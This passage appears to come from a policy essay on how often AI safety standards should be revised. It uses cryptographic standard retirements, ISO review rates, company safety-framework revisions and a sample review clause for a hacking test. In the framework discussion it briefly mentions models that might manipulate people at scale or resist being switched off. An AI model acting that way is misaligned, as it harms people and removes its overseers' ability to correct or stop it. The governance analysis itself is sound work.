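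Revision is slower across all subjects. In 2024 ISO published 1,126 new standards and revised 671, and it had 20,953 in total, according to the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*. If ISO reviews a fifth of that total each year, very roughly one review in six leads to a revision. In most of the others, the committee presumably confirms the existing text. Confirmation is usually right for screw thread standards, but routinely confirming hacking tests would be bad practice.

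Baron and colleagues also distinguish an upgrade, which adds to a standard and usually stays compatible with the old version, from a replacement, which removes old parts. They compared standards that have essential patents, which anyone following the standard would infringe, with similar standards that have none. Those with patents were more likely to be upgraded and less likely to be replaced. This could partly be because commercially important standards attract both patents and investment. But like a patent holder, a company that sells the official hacking test would have an incentive to keep adding tasks while opposing any change that dropped its software.

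### How the United States retired DES and SHA-1

In 1977 the US government adopted a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect sensitive but unclassified data. The cipher had about 72 quadrillion possible keys. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all of them in a day. The government disputed the estimate and kept the cipher.

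The Data Encryption Standard (DES) called for a review every five years, and the government renewed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993. At the 1993 review, NIST said it would consider stronger alternatives next time. It began looking for a successor in January 1997. That June, volunteers who had pooled thousands of computers found a DES key. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

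NIST still didn't withdraw DES. In October 1999 it published the last edition of the standard, *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999), which limited single DES to older systems and also specified Triple DES, a stronger method that applies the cipher three times. The successor, AES, became a standard in 2001. NIST proposed withdrawing DES in July 2004 and did so on 19 May 2005, because DES no longer protected federal information well enough (NIST, 2005). NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005), published with the withdrawal, gave agencies two more years to change over.

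SHA-1 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which people use when they sign documents digitally. If two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one also works for the other. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues described a way to find such a pair with about 2,000 times less work than trying files at random, but that was still too much computation to carry out.

NIST told agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, and later moved the deadline to the end of 2013. In February 2017, researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. In December 2022, NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 altogether by the end of 2030.

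| Event | DES | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Government adopts the standard | 1977 | 1995 |
| Researchers describe a credible attack | 1977 | February 2005 |
| Researchers carry out an attack publicly | June 1997 | February 2017 |
| A successor becomes a standard | November 2001 | August 2002 |
| NIST proposes or announces the end | July 2004 | December 2022 |
| Last date for government use | May 2007 | December 2030 |

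DES stayed in use for almost ten years after the first public break, and SHA-1 will have lasted nearly 26 years after the first credible attack. But the withdrawal of SHA-1 was better managed in one important way, because the deadline for new SHA-1 signatures passed more than three years before anybody could forge one in practice, whereas DES was already broken when NIST restricted it.

SHA-1's successor existed before the attack, so agencies could move to it. The search for a DES replacement took almost five years, and Triple DES filled part of the gap. In both cases NIST restricted new uses before old ones. Agencies could still check old SHA-1 signatures after they stopped making new ones, so they didn't have to re-sign every archived document. Algorithm agility also helped where engineers had designed for it.

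An AI committee can copy much of this. It can develop the next set of tasks while the current one still works, and stop accepting the old test for new models while keeping old reports readable. But it can't expect as much warning. Computing power grew fairly predictably, and cryptographers announced weaknesses years before criminals could exploit them. A test of hacking ability can become useless within a year, so a ten-year withdrawal period would outlast several generations of models.

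### Faster reviews in AI

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, changes every quarter. Trout and colleagues compare it with ISO/IEC 42001, which they expect to follow a five-year cycle. Certification to AIUC-1 requires passing quarterly performance tests.

AIUC-1 is revised more often than ISO/IEC 42001 because it is more detailed. It prescribes specific measures against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), such as filters that check answers against sources. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations and only requires organisations to define how they will verify and validate their systems.

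Trout and colleagues disclose that three of them, including Trout, work for the company that publishes AIUC-1. They acknowledge that the standard is more burdensome than the others and "something of a moving target", but the company has a commercial interest in quick, detailed standards. They don't show that companies certified to AIUC-1 suffer fewer losses.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models must assess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework is no longer adequate. The AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage reviews of the code itself, especially as standards emerge, but sets no interval for them.

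### Evidence and competition in company frameworks

Companies can easily revise their own safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind appears to have learned from evidence when it revised its framework in September 2025. The revision mostly added commitments. It introduced a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, citing the company's research on how such manipulation works, and it paid more attention to models that might resist being switched off.

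OpenAI's April 2025 revision is harder to judge. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its severe risks, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other measures. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the competitor. The clause has some logic, since holding back a dangerous ability does less good once it is available elsewhere. But it also lets the least careful developer weaken the rules for others.

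Anthropic was criticized in May 2025 for the timing of a change to its security standard. About a week before releasing its first model under a stricter security level, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that level had to withstand. The new wording may have described more realistically what its security could do, but a company that changes a requirement just before having to meet it will struggle to prove that.

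Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the unilateral promise, made in earlier versions, to pause if its safeguards weren't good enough for a model's abilities. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that no single company could meet some of the strictest requirements. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In place of the old promise, it promised to produce regular risk reports and publish safety goals.

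The problems with the tests justified rewriting the thresholds. They didn't by themselves justify a weaker promise, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could just as well become more cautious. Anthropic seems to have weakened the promise because of the argument about competitors, and it was fairly open about this. A pause by one company might achieve little, but customers and regulators who had relied on the promise had no say in whether to give it up.

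A committee can make this kind of change easier to judge by taking two separate votes, one on whether published evidence shows that the old requirement still serves its purpose and one on whether its burden is still acceptable. Competitive pressure can be a legitimate reason in the second vote, but members shouldn't be able to present it as a finding about the test.

### Planning to learn before the next review

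A review achieves little if nobody has gathered new evidence since the last one. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looked for American environmental, health and safety programmes that both committed in advance to re-examining a rule and worked to produce the knowledge needed for that re-examination. It found that such programmes were rare. This was an initial survey, so it doesn't establish exactly how rare they were, and their rarity doesn't mean that the approach fails.

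One of their examples is air pollution, where the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. After the agency set its first limits on very fine particles in 1997, Congress paid for a large research programme. An independent institute also reanalysed the data behind the two most important studies and largely confirmed their results. The agency didn't finish the next review until 2006, after its deadline, but by then it knew much more about the harm the particles did.

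ISO's systematic review covers only half of this approach, because it guarantees that somebody will ask whether a standard still works but doesn't fund the research needed to find out. For the forty tasks, the committee could decide on the day of publication which laboratory will compare test scores with models' behaviour in real use, who will pay for the work, and when the results are due. The results should be due a few months before the review, since a study that misses the vote may not be considered until the next one.

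### What frequent revision costs

Baron and colleagues describe good timing as a balance between the cost of renewing a standard and the cost of using outdated technology. They warn that replacing standards too often harms users, who need a stable basis before they invest.

A simple formula shows how the balance works. Suppose each revision costs everyone together *K*, and the yearly harm from an outdated standard starts at zero and grows by *a* for every year of its age. With a revision every *T* years, the average yearly cost is *K*/*T* + *aT*/2, which is lowest when

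*T* = √(2*K*/*a*).

If a revision of the hacking tasks costs $2 million and the yearly harm grows by $4 million a year, the committee should revise them annually, at a total cost of $4 million a year. Quarterly revision would cost $8.5 million a year and five-yearly revision $10.4 million. For the core of the standard, the harm might grow by only $160,000 a year, and then five years would be right. Even if the hacking tasks went out of date four times as fast, the best interval would only halve, to six months. (These figures are invented, and the formula doesn't cover catastrophes.)

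The total also doesn't show that revisions cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If each revision costs every company $30,000 in staff time and new tests, quarterly revisions cost each one $120,000 a year. That is 6% of revenue for a startup with sales of $2 million, and about 0.01% for a company with sales of $1 billion. A committee can reduce the burden by publishing free test software with each edition and letting companies that make only small changes to someone else's model rely on the original developer's test results.

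Auditors face a similar problem. If the committee issued a new edition every quarter, an auditor who needs three weeks to learn each one would spend twelve weeks a year learning them. The committee could help by listing exactly what changed in each edition and changing the audit procedure in only one edition a year.

Frequent editions also make it harder to compare scores over time, even if testers run some old models on every new set of tasks. Suppose each comparison between consecutive editions has a typical error of one task. If the errors are independent, they add up to about 2.8 tasks after eight editions, so a pass mark that began at 20 tasks could easily have drifted to the equivalent of 17 or 23. Testers can limit the drift by comparing each edition with several earlier ones.

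### A sample review clause

The invented clause below governs the test suite in Annex B. It would go in the core of the sample standard on hacking ability, which is the hardest part to change.

1. **Scheduled review.** The committee shall review the test suite every 12 months, in addition to the regular replacement of tasks. It shall publish the evidence it will consider at least 30 days before it votes.
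2. **Early review.** The secretary shall open a review within 14 days if:
   - a model that passed the test helps someone break into a real system without permission;
   - models from three developers each solve at least 36 of the forty tasks;
   - a developer releases a kind of system that the test can't assess; or
   - two independent laboratories show that the test passes a model already known to be dangerous.
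3. **Time limit.** The committee shall confirm, revise or withdraw the test suite within 90 days of the start of the review.
4. **Deadlock.** If the committee misses that limit, developers shall continue to run the test and report the scores, but a pass shall no longer count towards permission to release a model. Until the committee decides, an independent laboratory shall assess each new model before release.
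5. **Transition.** Developers may use a new edition immediately and shall use it for every model they release more than 60 days after its publication. If they use the old edition during those 60 days, they shall report results from both.
6. **Reasons.** The committee shall publish its evidence and its votes. A change that makes the test easier to pass needs a two-thirds majority.

Suppose a third developer's model solves 36 tasks on 10 January 2027. The secretary opens a review by 24 January, and the committee has until 24 April to decide. If the committee publishes a new edition on 24 April, every developer has to use it for models released after 23 June, less than six months after the trigger.

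The deadlock rule matters most because it determines who gains from delay. If the old test kept its full effect during a deadlock, developers that found it easy could win by refusing to agree. If the requirement lapsed instead, developers that didn't want any test could win the same way. Clause 4 makes both groups pay for outside assessments until the committee reaches a decision. The laboratories that do these assessments would earn money from a deadlock, so they shouldn't have a vote on ending it.

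The clause could still fail. Laboratories may not have enough staff to assess every new model, which would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. A developer might also hide an incident to avoid a review, so the secretary should accept reports from customers, researchers and the public. And if a law cites a dated edition, the regulator must agree in advance that clause 4 also affects legal compliance. Otherwise a developer could keep using a pass that the committee no longer accepts.
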